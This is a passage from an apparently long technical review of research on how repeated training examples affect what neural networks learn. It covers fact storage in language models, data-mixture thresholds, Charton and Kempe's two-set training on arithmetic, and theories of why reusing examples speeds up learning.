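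When the set of training equations was small, the transformer worked out which of them best fitted the examples. It did well on those equations and poorly on new ones. When the set was large, it behaved almost like ridge regression, a standard method that estimates the coefficients directly from the examples, and it could solve equations it had never seen.

The change was gradual when the amount of training was fixed, but the effect of further training reversed between 16,384 and 32,768 equations. Just below this threshold, more sequences per equation made the transformer rely more on the equations in its training data. Above it, the same extra training brought its answers closer to ridge regression, even on new equations. Repeating tasks therefore helped or harmed the general ability depending on the number of distinct tasks. Training included about 7,800 sequences per equation with 16,384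 equations and about 3,900 with 32,768.

Nobody has explained this threshold. The transformer could always have reached a lower training loss by learning the exact set of equations, so the loss alone does not explain the switch. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, and making a small transformer deeper or wider raised it. Raventós and colleagues suspect that training has a built-in tendency to favour the general method. They also note that it is hard to define a distinct task in ordinary text.

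### Facts: the same content in different words

A model can memorise a text without being able to answer questions about it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six facts, such as birth date, university and employer, in a fixed order. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on questions about the rest.

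After 540 passes over one biography per person, a model with 124 million parameters had memorised the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, because the birth date always came straight after the name. A model more than five times as large also failed after 1,350 passes.

When the training data instead contained five biographies of each person, with different wording and the sentences in random order, accuracy rose to 96.6%. Different wording alone gave 41%, and five different orders of the same sentences gave 70%.

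To see how the models stored the facts, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to identify each fact from a model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on one biography per person, the classifier could identify the employer only 2% of the time until just before the employer was due to appear, when accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the earlier sentences, which didn't help it answer questions that gave only the name. When the model had trained on five varied biographies per person, the classifier could identify the employer almost every time as soon as the model had read the name.

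Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on several versions of each biography for one group of people, whom they called celebrities, and on a single version for everyone else. The varied biographies significantly improved accuracy on questions about the second group too. A likely reason is that the celebrities' biographies taught the model to attach facts to names, and it then stored the other people's facts in the same way.

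The classifier results explain why a model can be unable to use a fact it has memorised, and changing the training text changed the outcome as expected from this explanation. They do not explain why training on fixed text leads to the less useful form of storage. The effect also occurs in larger models. Allen-Zhu and Li found similar results with a billion-parameter model and data on 20 million invented people, and they report that another team confirmed the findings on a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters.

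### Mixture thresholds: when a fact is worth storing

In real pretraining, text dense with facts is a small part of a larger mix. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into educational web pages and measured how many of the facts a model could recall. They varied the wording and sentence order each time a biography appeared, so any failure to recall the facts was not due to seeing them in a single fixed text.

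A model with 70 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens, recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the training data. Recall began to rise steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters and four times as many biographies recalled almost nothing at 30% and about 80% of the facts at 40%. When the researchers held the share constant and used larger models, recall also jumped from near zero to above 60%.

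More training barely helped below the threshold. When the share of biographies was 20%, the smaller model still recalled almost nothing after training on each one about 3,000 times. As the share fell, the training needed to reach a given level of recall grew in inverse proportion to the share when it was high, but exponentially or faster when it was low.

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by treating a model as a store of limited capacity. Training that minimises the average loss should use each unit of capacity where it reduces that loss most. Suppose a model can hold 100 units of information and the facts in the biographies would take up 20. Each unit used for facts lowers the loss on the biographies by 0.05. Web text has a few very common patterns and many rarer ones, so each further unit used for it helps less. If the web loss is 100/m when m units are used for web text, one more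 unit lowers it by about 0.0156 when m is 80 and by 0.01 when m is 100.

If biographies make up 10% of the training text, a unit of capacity used for facts lowers the average loss by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. Even the hundredth unit used for web text lowers it by 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, so the best model stores no facts, although it has room for all of them. At a share of 25%, a unit used for facts lowers the loss by 0.0125, while each unit used for web text beyond the eightieth lowers it by at most 0.75 × 0.0156 = 0.0117, so the best model stores every fact. In this example, the best model goes from storing no facts to storing all of them as the share rises from about 17% to 24%. Increasing the model's size can have the same effect. With the share kept at 10%, the best model stores no facts up to a capacity of 134 units and all of them from 154.

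Hernandez and colleagues used a similar trade-off to explain why models memorised a repeated pool at the expense of everything else. Gu and colleagues also derive how the threshold should change with model size:

r_threshold ∝ 1/(p · M^(α+1)).

M is the model's capacity, p is how often each fact comes up within the biographies, and α measures how quickly the loss on web text falls as models grow. They estimated α separately at 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283, but measured 1.152 in an experiment with biographies of different frequencies. At the measured value, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

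This jump is better explained than the others, because the theory predicts both the threshold and roughly how it changes with model size. However, the theory describes the best model that a given capacity allows, so it does not predict how long training takes to reach it. Most of the experiments used facts about invented people, but Gu and colleagues found similar thresholds when they trained models to calculate the slope of a line between two points, so the effect isn't limited to facts.

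They report that the threshold in the share of biographies persists in models of 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They also tested published models from the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families on questions about Wikipedia facts, using page views to roughly estimate how often each fact occurs in web text. In general, larger models within a family could recall facts about less popular subjects, as the theory predicts. This test is less direct because nobody counted the facts in the training data. A mixed source such as Wikipedia may show no sudden jump overall, since different facts can cross their thresholds at different points.

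When fact-dense text has to remain a small share of the mix, the theory suggests discarding some of it so that the remaining facts come up more often. In one experiment by Gu and colleagues, a 410-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing from a set of 1.28 million biographies, even when they made up 30% of the text. Keeping only a random quarter of the biographies raised accuracy to 23.5%. Keeping half gave 37.5%, and keeping 56% gave 39.8%. At 62.5%, each biography was again too rare, and accuracy was nearly zero. In a test with real Wikipedia biographies, a pretrained model that continued training on them learned four times as many facts when half of the biographies were discarded.

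## 2024: transformers that learn arithmetic only when examples repeat

In late 2024 François Charton and Julia Kempe trained small transformers on arithmetic. Some models trained on repeated examples learned a task that others failed to learn from a larger number of fresh ones. A program generated all the problems, so the researchers could have used only fresh examples but chose to repeat them. They presented the work at two workshops of NeurIPS 2024, a machine learning conference. *Repeated Examples Help Learn Arithmetic* (Charton and Kempe, 2024) covers the greatest common divisor and multiplication with remainders. The longer *Emergent Properties with Repeated Examples* adds the eigenvalues of matrices.

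### The tasks and the models

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both, so the GCD of 12 and 18 is 6. The models received two numbers of up to a million, written in base 1000, where 123,456 has two digits, 123 and 456.

In the second task, a model had to multiply two numbers and give the remainder after division by 67. Charton and Kempe used up to 100 million distinct pairs. Numbers below 67 form only 4,489 pairs, so most of the numbers were much larger, and no model could be trained on every possible pair.

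The third task was to find the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix, a square table of numbers that transforms vectors. The eigenvalues are the factors by which the matrix stretches or shrinks vectors in certain directions. A 10-by-10 matrix has ten of them, and standard software finds them by successive approximation. A model's answer counted as correct if it was within a small margin of the true values.

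The models had 22 to 35 million parameters. Each started from random parameters, learned a single task and made one update for every 64 examples.

Accuracy on random pairs would be a poor measure for the GCD task, because most random pairs have a small GCD. The probability that two random numbers have the GCD k is 6/(π²k²), which is 61% for k = 1 and 0.006% for k = 100. A model that always answered 1 would be right 61% of the time. The researchers therefore tested each GCD from 1 to 100 on about 1,000 pairs and counted how many of the 100 the model got right.

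### Charton's earlier result on the choice of numbers

This score comes from *Learning the greatest common divisor* (2023), in which Charton trained transformers on a constant supply of fresh pairs. The models learned to test for one divisor after another, and answered with the largest number they had learned that divided both inputs. They did not learn Euclid's algorithm, the usual method for finding a GCD.

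The divisors the models learned first depended on the base the numbers were written in. In both base 10 and base 1000, the last digit shows whether a number is divisible by 2 or 5, which makes those divisors easy to learn. One base-1000 model soon learned to predict the 13 GCDs up to 100 that are products of small powers of 2 and 5. Its training loss then stayed flat for about 30 million examples. When it learned to recognise multiples of 3, its accuracy on pairs with a GCD of 3 rose from 0.2% to 93% within 1.5 million examples. Combining 3 with the divisors it had already learned brought the number of GCDs it predicted correctly to 22.

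When a model learns a new prime, it also learns several of its multiples, so scores on this task rise in steps. By the formula above, a model that correctly predicts those 22 GCDs is already right on about 94% of random pairs, so most of the difference between a score of 22 and one of 70 comes from rare cases.

Charton then changed which numbers the models trained on. When every number up to a million is equally likely, 90% of them are above 100,000, and pairs like 6 and 9 almost never appear. He drew the numbers from a log-uniform distribution, which gives as many one-digit as six-digit numbers. The best score in base 1000 rose from 22 to 71, although the test still used uniformly drawn numbers. Making large GCDs more common as well, so that the probability of a GCD of k was proportional to 1/k instead of 1/k², raised the score to 91.

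Charton suggested that memorising easy cases helped the models with harder ones, much as learning multiplication tables helps children. He distinguished this from curriculum learning, in which training moves from easy examples to hard ones, because his mix of examples stayed the same throughout.

His change made small numbers more common, but it also made examples repeat. About 3% of the training pairs had both numbers below 10, and only 81 such pairs exist. Across 300 million examples, each of them appeared more than 100,000 times on average. The gain could have come from these examples being easy or from their being repeated. The 2024 experiments separate the two explanations, because Charton and Kempe repeated examples they had picked at random.

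### One training set, repeated more or less often

In their first experiments, Charton and Kempe trained each model on a single set of examples and varied the size of the set. On the GCD task, after about 1 billion training examples, models trained on 25 million distinct examples, each repeated about 40 times, scored 62, while models given unlimited fresh examples scored 27.

Multiplication modulo 67 showed a sharper contrast. With a training budget of 600 million examples, 7 of 25 models trained on 50 million distinct examples reached 99% accuracy, as did 6 of 25 trained on 25 million. None of the 60 models trained on 100 million distinct examples or on unlimited data (30 each) reached even 50%. If repetition made no difference, the chance that all seven successes in the 50-million and unlimited-data groups would fall in the 50-million group would be about 1 in 420.

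These results apply to a fixed amount of training. None of the models with 50 million distinct examples had reached 99% after 300 million training examples, and only 2 of 25 had after 450 million. Models with 100 million distinct examples were slower, but they might also have learned the task with more training.

On the eigenvalues of 10-by-10 matrices, 4 of 30 four-layer models learned from repeated examples, and none learned from unlimited data.

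A training set can also be too small. Charton and Kempe trained ten models on the same 200,000 examples of 5-by-5 matrices, with different random starting points. In all ten, the loss on new matrices stopped falling after about ten passes through the set, or 2 million examples. Six models then began to overfit, and their accuracy stayed at about 2%. In the other four, the loss dropped again and accuracy rose above 95%. They began to overfit only after about 50 passes, and by then overfitting did little harm.

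So a model had to learn the method before it began to overfit, and with this little data, chance determined which happened first. The same limit appeared on the GCD task. When about 400,000 pairs supplied 99% of the training examples, the best of five models scored only 19, lower than models trained on fresh data.

### Two-set training

Charton and Kempe tried to combine the repetition a small training set gives with the protection a large one gives against overfitting. They split the data at random into a small set that the model would see often and a large set that it would see rarely, and called this two-set training.

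Suppose there are N distinct examples, of which S are in the small set, and the training budget is T. Each training example comes from the small set with probability p and from the large set otherwise. The model then draws about pT examples from the small set, so it sees each of them

pT/S

times on average. The remaining (1 − p)T draws are spread over N − S examples, so it sees each of those

(1 − p)T/(N − S)

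times. If p = S/N, both numbers equal T/N and the method is the same as ordinary training.

The best GCD experiment used 100 million distinct examples (N) and 600 million training examples in total, counting repeats (T). A quarter of the total (p = 0.25) came from a small set of 50,000 (S). That was 150 million training examples, so each member of the small set appeared about 3,000 times. The other 450 million came from the remaining 99.95 million distinct examples, which appeared about 4.5 times each, slightly fewer than the six times expected with ordinary training. A batch contained 16 examples from the small set on average, and each member of the set recurred about once every 200,000 training examples, or 3,100 updates.

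Models trained in this way scored 69 on average. Charton and Kempe give two figures for ordinary training with the same budgets, 27 and 37. Their other results are compatible with either, since models with unlimited data averaged 25 after the same amount of training, and the best of five models trained on 50 million examples scored 49. Two-set training therefore nearly doubled or more than doubled the score, depending on which figure is right. When unlimited fresh data replaced the large set, two-set training raised the average from 25 to 67.

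Ordinary training on a smaller set of examples also achieved much of this gain. Comparing the best of five models, ordinary training on 25 million examples scored 61, against 63 for two-set training. The difference was large only when there was more data. Ordinary training scored 49 against 72 with 50 million examples, and 28 against 70 with unlimited data. It also caught up, or nearly did, when it ran for longer. With 50 million distinct examples, that took about 1 billion training examples, counting repeats. On this task, two-set training mainly made learning faster, and it removed the need to find the right size for a single set.

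Two-set training made modular multiplication learnable at data budgets where ordinary training had failed completely. The table shows how many models reached 99% accuracy after 600 million training examples, with the best two-set setting for each data budget.

| Distinct examples | One set | Two sets |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 6 of 25 | 5 of 10 |
| 50 million | 7 of 25 | 5 of 10 |
| 100 million | 0 of 30 | 14 of 26 |
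| Unlimited | 0 of 30 | 15 of 26 |

The first two rows are weak evidence. Five successes out of ten could be luck, especially as this was the best result from five settings. Over all five settings with 25 million examples, 11 of 50 models succeeded, which is no better than ordinary training. The evidence at 100 million examples is much stronger, because at least 6 of 26 models learned the task in each of the six settings tried.

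The best settings also differed between tasks. With 100 million distinct examples, multiplication worked best with small sets of 2.5 to 10 million examples, each seen 30 to 60 times. The GCD task had needed a small set of only 50,000. Multiplication was also more sensitive to the settings. With unlimited data and p = 0.25, 15 of 26 models learned the task when the small set had 2.5 million examples, and none did when it had 5 million. Anyone applying the method to a new task would have to search for S and p, and the comparison doesn't include the compute used for that search.

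The eigenvalue result is the least certain. Charton and Kempe trained 105 models on 10-by-10 matrices with small repeated sets of seven sizes, and 9 of them passed 60% accuracy. All five comparison models, which trained on unlimited data without a repeated set, failed. But if the true success rate was 9 in 105 for both groups, all five would still fail about 64% of the time. The claim that repetition made the task learnable depends more on the earlier single-set runs, where the success rate was also low.

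### What the variations rule out

Charton and Kempe changed several parts of the method on the GCD task to find out which of them mattered.

They first tried choosing the repeated examples deliberately rather than at random. If two-set training worked because the small set happened to contain easy or informative examples, a well-chosen set should do much better than a random one. They tested sets of small numbers, sets with common GCDs and sets with rare ones, each with four combinations of S and p. Random sets averaged between 59 and 69, and almost none of the chosen sets beat the best of these. The exception was a set drawn from the log-uniform distributions Charton had found helpful in 2023, which reached 73.

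The training setup counts against curriculum learning as an explanation. The repeated examples were no easier than the rest, and they made up the same share of the training throughout, so the models did not progress from easy examples to hard ones.

The researchers conclude that choosing the examples has at best a marginal effect, which is true of the final scores but not of the speed of learning. The fastest model with the log-uniform set needed 88 million training examples to reach a score of 60, while the fastest with a random set needed 373 million. A bad choice also lowered the average score, to between 30 and 54 when every repeated pair had a GCD that was a product of only 2s and 5s. On this task, a better distribution for all the data works better than two-set training, since Charton's 2023 models scored 91 without a special repeated set. The advantage of random repetition is that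 it doesn't require knowing which examples are useful.

To test whether 3,000 repeats caused overfitting that held the models back, the researchers replaced the small set with new examples at intervals. With a small set of 250,000 examples and p = 0.25, a fixed set would appear 600 times. Models whose set changed after 25, 50 or 100 appearances scored 62, 61 and 63, about the same as with a fixed set. Overfitting to the small set was therefore not limiting the score, and a model doesn't need hundreds of repeats of the same example, or the same small set throughout training. Ten appearances seemed too few with this value of p, since the score fell to 56, and to 49 with larger sets.

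The third variation made the method fail. Normally, every batch of 64 contained examples from both sets. When each batch came from only one set, with the same overall proportions, no GCD model scored above 15, compared with 62 to 69 for mixed batches. On multiplication, accuracy fell from at least 67% on average to about 4%. The models still saw every example as often as before, so the number of repeats alone can't explain the benefit. It must also depend partly on repeated and fresh examples contributing to the same update.

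Repetition also helped without a sharp division into two sets. Charton and Kempe put the examples in a random order and made the probability of drawing each one decline smoothly along the list. With the best rate of decline, the best of five GCD models scored 65, and 13 of 25 models learned multiplication to 95% accuracy. Repetition still helped when they changed the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, or added weight decay. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, lowered most of the scores, but two-set training still scored much higher than one-set training when data was plentiful.

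None of these tests explains how a network can respond differently to an example because it saw the same one 200,000 examples earlier, and Charton and Kempe leave that question open.

### Similar results on other tasks

Liu and colleagues found the same kind of advantage on four other tasks, using two-layer transformers. These included modular addition, which is closely related to Charton and Kempe's multiplication task, and linear regression from examples in the input. A third task was sparse parity, in which the input is a list of values that are each +1 or −1, and the network has to discover which few positions to multiply together to get the answer.

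Liu and colleagues also tested parity with a simpler type of network, using the whole training set for every update. The input had 20 values, six of which mattered, giving 2²⁰, or about a million, possible inputs. Training on a random 16,384 of them took 1,500 updates, while training on all of them took more than 2,000. Because each update on the small set also processed 64 times fewer examples, they estimated that it used about 100 times less compute. The small set needed fewer updates even though each example in either set appeared only once per update.

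Liu and colleagues' training schedule is hard to reconcile with the failure of unmixed batches. For several tasks, they trained first on a small subset and then on larger ones, so early batches contained nothing from outside the subset, yet the networks still learned faster than with the large set alone. But Charton and Kempe's unmixed batches alternated between the two sets throughout training, while Liu and colleagues enlarged the set a few times and never went back. The tasks and networks also differed, and nobody has run both schedules on the same task.

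*The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) describes a related effect in a synthetic regression task, in which the same content recurred across training examples with some probability. More repetition made the model learn sooner, even when the test contained no repeats. The advantage was temporary, as in the GCD results, where ordinary training eventually caught up.

These studies make it unlikely that the effect comes from a quirk of one team's code. They do not repeat the GCD or eigenvalue experiments, so the exact scores still depend on one group's runs, mostly with three to six models per setting on the GCD task. Single runs would be unreliable, since models with identical settings but different starting points often ended at opposite extremes. On multiplication with 50 million examples, for instance, 22 of 25 models passed 50% accuracy but only 7 reached 99%, because many stalled just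 above 50%.

### The opposite result in pretraining

Two-set training closely resembles the experiments in which repeated text damaged language models. In both cases, a minority of the training examples come from a small random sample repeated many times, and the rest are fresh data. The table compares the best GCD setting with two of the most harmful settings in pretraining.

| | Repeated share of training | Size of repeated set, relative to all training | Passes over repeated set | Parameters | Effect |
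|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charton and Kempe | 25% | 0.008% | 3,000 | 22–35 million | score of 69 instead of 27 or 37 |
| Chudnovsky and colleagues | 10% | 0.007% | about 1,400 | 34 million | loss of a run with 19% less compute |
| Hernandez and colleagues | 10% | 0.1% | 100 | 800 million | loss of a model half the size |

Model size can't be the whole explanation, since Chudnovsky and colleagues' smallest model was about as large as Charton and Kempe's and still did worse with repeats. Mixing repeated and fresh examples can't be the whole explanation either, since Chudnovsky and colleagues scattered the repeated documents at random through the fresh ones, as two-set training does.

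GCD problems also differ from web text in that they all follow the same exact rule, so whatever a network learns from 50,000 pairs applies to all the others. Much of what a model memorises from 50,000 tokens of web text, such as names and turns of phrase, is useless elsewhere. The arithmetic problems came from a generator that makes no mistakes, while web text is noisy.

The measures also differ. The GCD score gives rare and common divisors the same weight, and multiplication models tend to jump from one level of accuracy to another. The pretraining studies measured average loss, which can hide such changes. If Charton and Kempe had measured accuracy on random pairs, repetition would still have improved the GCD results, but only by a few percentage points.

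The language models were also already improving steadily on fresh text, while the arithmetic models had stalled on fresh problems, so repetition had more room to help the arithmetic models. No experiment has varied these differences one at a time, and one or more of them could explain the opposite results.

Charton and Kempe suggest that repetition may already be helping language models, because web text and public code contain so many quotations, copied passages and duplicated functions, and that adding more would then help little. Liu and colleagues likewise don't expect small sets to have an advantage in most real text, partly because it already contains many near copies and partly because it lacks a clear structure. But Chudnovsky and colleagues' repeated pool did harm even in a deduplicated corpus, so existing duplicates are at most part of the explanation.

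Liu and colleagues thought the benefit was more likely to appear in structured tasks such as formal reasoning. Charton and Kempe thought it was more likely to appear in fine-tuning, where developers use curated datasets with fewer repeats.

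## 2024–2026: theories of why a smaller repeated set is learned faster

Charton and Kempe showed that repetition can help a network learn but did not explain how. Earlier in 2024, theorists had begun to study a related question in networks simple enough for proofs, and by mid-2026 there were three explanations. First, a second update on an example can use information about its label that the first update can't. Second, items that recur across examples can help attention focus on the right part of the input. Third, chance imbalances in a small sample can enlarge weights that would slow learning in the rest of the network if they stayed small.

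### Using the same example twice

Most of the theory on reused examples concerns a task called the single-index model. Each input x is a list of d independent, normally distributed random numbers. The label is y = g(z), where g is some function and z = θ·x is a weighted sum of those numbers. The network has to find the unknown weights θ, which amount to a direction in d-dimensional space. About d examples are enough in principle, but gradient descent that uses each example only once can need many more.

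Theorists explain the difference by which averages a learner can obtain. In a general statistical query, the learner picks any function of an input and its label, and receives the average of that function over all the data, with a small error. In a correlational query, it can only pick a function φ of the input x, and receives the average of φ(x) multiplied by the label y. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024) point out in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* that the gradient of the squared error contains the label only in products of this form. A network that sees each example once is therefore, roughly speaking, limited to correlational queries.

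Suppose the label is y = g(z) = z³ − 3z. For a normally distributed z, the average of z² is 1 and the average of z⁴ is 3, so the average of y·z is 3 − 3 = 0. The average of y·z² is also 0, because positive and negative values of z cancel. The label correlates with z³, but a network's random initial weights are almost perpendicular to θ, where a third-order correlation barely affects the gradient. Cubing the labels would solve this problem by making them correlate with z, since the average of y³·z is 324.

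A second update on the same example produces such powers of the label. Take a single neuron with output σ(w·x), where σ is a fixed non-linear function and the weights w start at zero. Looking only at the part of the gradient that contains the label, the first update with learning rate η gives w = η σ′(0) y x, where σ′ is the slope of σ. A second update on the same example adds

η · y · σ′(η σ′(0) ‖x‖² y) · x.

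The label now also appears inside σ′. Since σ′ is usually non-linear, expanding it gives terms in y², y³ and so on. These terms are substantial when η is around 1/d, because ‖x‖², the sum of the squared inputs, is about d. If the second update used a fresh example, σ′ would contain the old example's label instead of the new one's, and the effect would be small because two random inputs are nearly perpendicular.

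Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, proved that two updates on the same large batch can be enough for the weights to overlap clearly with θ when g is a function such as z³ − 3z. In simulations with d = 5,000 and batches of 15,000 examples, a network given a new batch for every update learned nothing about θ, although it saw more distinct examples. Neither method found θ in a fixed number of updates when g was z⁴ − 6z² + 3. This function has the same value for z and −z, so no transformation of the label correlates with z.

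*Repetita Iuvant* (Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues, 2024) showed that large batches aren't necessary. They processed one example at a time, taking a trial step on it and then using the gradient at the new position for the actual update. The table shows how the number of examples needed to find θ grows with d, ignoring constants.

| g(z) | One ordinary step per example | Trial step and update on each example |
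|---|---|---|
| z if positive, otherwise 0 | d | d |
| z² − 1 | d log d | d log d |
| z³ − 3z | d² | d |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | d³ | d log d |

For the cubic function with d = 1,000, this is a thousandfold reduction. Smoothing the loss reduces the one-pass requirement from d² to d^1.5, but by the usual estimate no practical method limited to correlational queries can do better. Reuse makes no difference in the first two rows, where the label already correlates with z or z².

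The proof covers only consecutive steps, but the two uses of an example probably don't have to be consecutive. The first use changes the weights along the direction of x in a way that depends on y. Other inputs are nearly perpendicular to x in high dimensions, so training on them should leave most of that change in place. Arnaboldi and colleagues therefore expect the same benefit from ordinary training over several passes. This might explain how a network could respond differently to an example because it saw the same one 200,000 examples earlier, a question Charton and Kempe left open.

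Lee and colleagues proved that, for any polynomial g, reusing examples allows a two-layer network not only to find a direction that overlaps with θ but also to predict labels with low error on new inputs. The number of examples and updates needed is only slightly larger than d. Their guarantee requires training the first layer before the second and using specially chosen activation functions.

They also trained a more ordinary network with 1,024 neurons on the cubic function. It reached low test error with about d distinct examples when it reused them, whereas one-pass training showed no sign of learning θ even with d² or more examples. The network that reused its data made 16,384 updates on the full set, so the experiment shows a saving in data but not necessarily in compute.

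This theory explains less about tasks with discrete answers. If a label can only be +1 or −1, any function of it equals a constant plus a multiple of the label, so transforming it reveals nothing new. Arnaboldi and colleagues confirmed that the sign of a product of three inputs stays hard to learn even with repetition. In their simulations, the task became learnable when they added a term that revealed one of the inputs, since the network could then use that input to find the other two. According to Liu and colleagues, general queries have no advantage over correlational ones on discrete problems, including modular addition. This result would also apply to Charton and Kempe's two tasks with whole numbers.

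The theory also explains why using an example twice can be better than using it once, but not why a small set repeated many times should be better than a large set repeated a few times. In Charton and Kempe's multiplication task, for example, some models succeeded when they saw each example 12 times, while all of them failed with twice as many examples seen six times each. Liu and colleagues separated the effect of set size from that of repetition by using the whole training set for every update, so that large and small sets repeated equally often. Networks still learned the cubic single-index task faster from the small set.

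### Recurring items and attention

Attention in a transformer combines information from the tokens of a sequence, giving each token a weight. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Nicolas Zucchet and colleagues study how attention learns to concentrate on a few relevant tokens. Their toy model receives T random vectors of d numbers each and has to output the last vector multiplied by a fixed matrix W\*. The model takes a weighted average of the vectors and multiplies it by its own matrix W, so it has to learn both the weights and W.

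At the start W is zero and every token has the same weight, 1/T. Shifting attention to the last token can't improve the output while W is zero, so the attention scores receive no gradient. W does receive one, but it is weak because the relevant token makes up only a small part of the average. Let w measure how far W has moved towards W\*, and Δ how much the attention score of the last token exceeds the others. Near the start of training,

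dw/dt ≈ (1 + Δ)/(T√d) and dΔ/dt ≈ w/(T√d).

So w grows first, which allows Δ to grow, and each then accelerates the other. The loss hardly changes for a long time and then falls quickly. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the length of the plateau is proportional to T√d, so the plateau roughly doubles when the sequence length doubles or the dimension quadruples. Simulations of the toy model closely matched this prediction.

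One way repetition can shorten the plateau is by making the task itself easier. If the relevant token appears B times in a sequence of T tokens, the model no longer has to find one token among T. It gives the relevant token a total weight of B/T from the start, and the plateau becomes B times shorter.

When an item recurs across examples, each sequence is as hard as before. The researchers modelled this by replacing the relevant token with one particular vector in a share p of the training sequences. W learned to handle the frequent vector early, which gave the attention scores a useful gradient. Better attention then sped up learning for all other vectors. In the toy model, the length of the plateau was approximately proportional to

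T√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²).

With d = 64, p = 0.1 shortens the plateau by about 17%, and p = 0.25 shortens it by more than half. With d = 256, p = 0.1 shortens it by 46%. When p is very small, the formula gives no gain, because the frequent vector doesn't appear often enough to be learned much earlier than the others. The gains are temporary because W is trained less on the other vectors, which eventually slows learning.

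The researchers then trained ordinary two-layer transformers on a similar task in which the position of the relevant token varied. Both kinds of repetition still shortened the plateau, but its length depended on T and d differently than in the toy model. For example, it grew as d^1.29 rather than the predicted d^0.5. No simple power law fitted the results for repetition across examples.

They also used a recall task, in which each sequence lists pairs of tokens and ends with the first token of one pair, and the transformer has to supply the second. Transformers usually do this with an induction head, which requires concentrated attention in two layers. Repeating the queried token within a sequence made the skill appear up to four times sooner, and drawing it more often from a set of two favoured tokens made it appear up to twice as soon. Too much repetition led to overfitting. For example,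 when the queried token appears several times in a sequence, a model can often answer correctly by choosing the most frequent second token, which fails on sequences without repeats. The theory doesn't cover this overfitting, because it predicts how fast a model learns its training task, not how well it generalises.

Gopalani and Hu's experiments on plateaus provide independent evidence that attention is the bottleneck. Multiplying the attention on the relevant tokens by 10 from the start shortened the plateau, while multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened it. They used new sequences for every update, so their results support the explanation of the plateau but not the claim that repetition shortens it.

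The toy model makes one token frequent and keeps the rest of every sequence new, whereas Charton and Kempe repeated complete problems chosen at random. A random set of 50,000 pairs of numbers has no item that makes up a tenth of the training data, but it does have smaller imbalances that arise by chance. Liu and colleagues base their explanation on these imbalances.

### Chance correlations and slow layers

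Liu and colleagues attribute most of the gap in learning speed between small and large training sets to sampling bias, meaning correlations that appear by chance in a finite sample but not in the full population. These correlations carry no information about the task, but they can affect how fast the layers of a network grow.

Their proof uses sparse parity with d input values, two of which multiply to give the label y. The network computes

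f(x) = ½ a (w·x)²,

where w contains the first-layer weights, rescaled to length 1 after every update, and a is the second-layer weight. To solve the task, w has to point along the two relevant inputs. The gradient for w is proportional to a, so w learns slowly while a is small. The usual starting weights make a about 1/√m, where m is the width of the network. With m = 1,000,000, a starts at about 0.001.

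At each update, a changes in proportion to the average of y(w·x)² over the training set. For random weights, this average is about 1/d over the full population. In a random sample of N examples, chance adds a deviation of about 1/√N, which is larger than 1/d when N is below d². With d = 100 and N = 1,000, 1/d is 0.01 and 1/√N is about 0.032, so a grows about three times as fast on the sample.

The theorem describes training in two phases:

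1. The network trains on the small sample until a reaches about (Nd)^(−1/4), which is 0.056 in this example. At 0.032 per update, that takes about two updates. A larger a would speed up the next phase, but w would meanwhile drift too far towards the accidental patterns of the sample.
2. The network switches to the full population. Each update strengthens the correct direction in w by a factor of about 1 + ηa relative to the other directions, so the number of updates needed is roughly proportional to 1/a, or 18 here.

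For N between d and d², m larger than d, and a constant learning rate, Theorem 1 bounds the total number of updates by a constant times

(Nd)^(1/4) · log(d/ε) · √log(d/δ).

Here ε is the permitted error in w, and δ is a small allowance for unlucky samples. The bound falls as N gets smaller. It holds with some fixed probability over the starting weights and the sample, because a and w have to start with compatible signs. Without the first phase, Liu and colleagues' bound is proportional to √m · log(d/ε). If we ignore constants and logarithms, the bounds in this example are 18 updates with the first phase and 1,000 without it.

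But both numbers come from upper bounds, and the second is very loose because it assumes a stays near 0.001, when a also grows during training on the full population. In this example, a would grow by about 0.01 per update and reach 0.056 after about six updates. By the same rough estimate, training directly on the population would take about 24 updates, compared with 20 for the two phases. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the dependence on 1/a could probably be reduced to log(1/a), which is about 7 here instead of 1,000. So the theorem shows how a small sample can speed up the start of training, but it doesn't prove that training on the full population is much slower.

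### Testing the explanation

The experiments provide better evidence. Liu and colleagues found that the gap persists when every update uses the whole training set, which rules out explanations based on noise between batches.

Their estimate of a 100-fold saving on parity with 20 inputs, six of them relevant, roughly fits their update counts, which are 1,500 on the small set and "more than 2000" on the full set. If the full set took exactly 2,000 updates, the totals would be 24.6 million and 2.1 billion training examples, an 85-fold saving. A 100-fold saving would require about 2,340 updates on the full set, which is consistent with the reported count.

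Most of this saving comes from each update requiring less computation, since the number of updates falls by only about a quarter. Someone with access to the full population wouldn't need to process all of it for every update, so the comparison exaggerates the practical benefit.

Training in small batches gives a fairer comparison. Liu and colleagues compared two transformer runs on the same parity task, one using only fresh data and the other repeating smaller sets in six phases. The phases started with 100 passes over a set equal to 0.1% of the fresh-data run's data and ended with four passes over 10% of it. Both runs processed the same total number of examples, but the transformer trained on repeated data learned much faster. A schedule that moved to a larger set once training accuracy reached 75%, or after 50 passes, worked about as well.

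The researchers also tested whether the small set helps because its inputs are unbalanced, since parity is easier to learn when some input values are +1 more often than −1. When they removed these imbalances from the small set, networks learned just as fast. They then trained networks on fresh examples with the imbalances of a small sample built in. This helped much less than repeating a small set, unless the imbalances were copied from a sample of about 32 examples, which is far too few to learn the task from.

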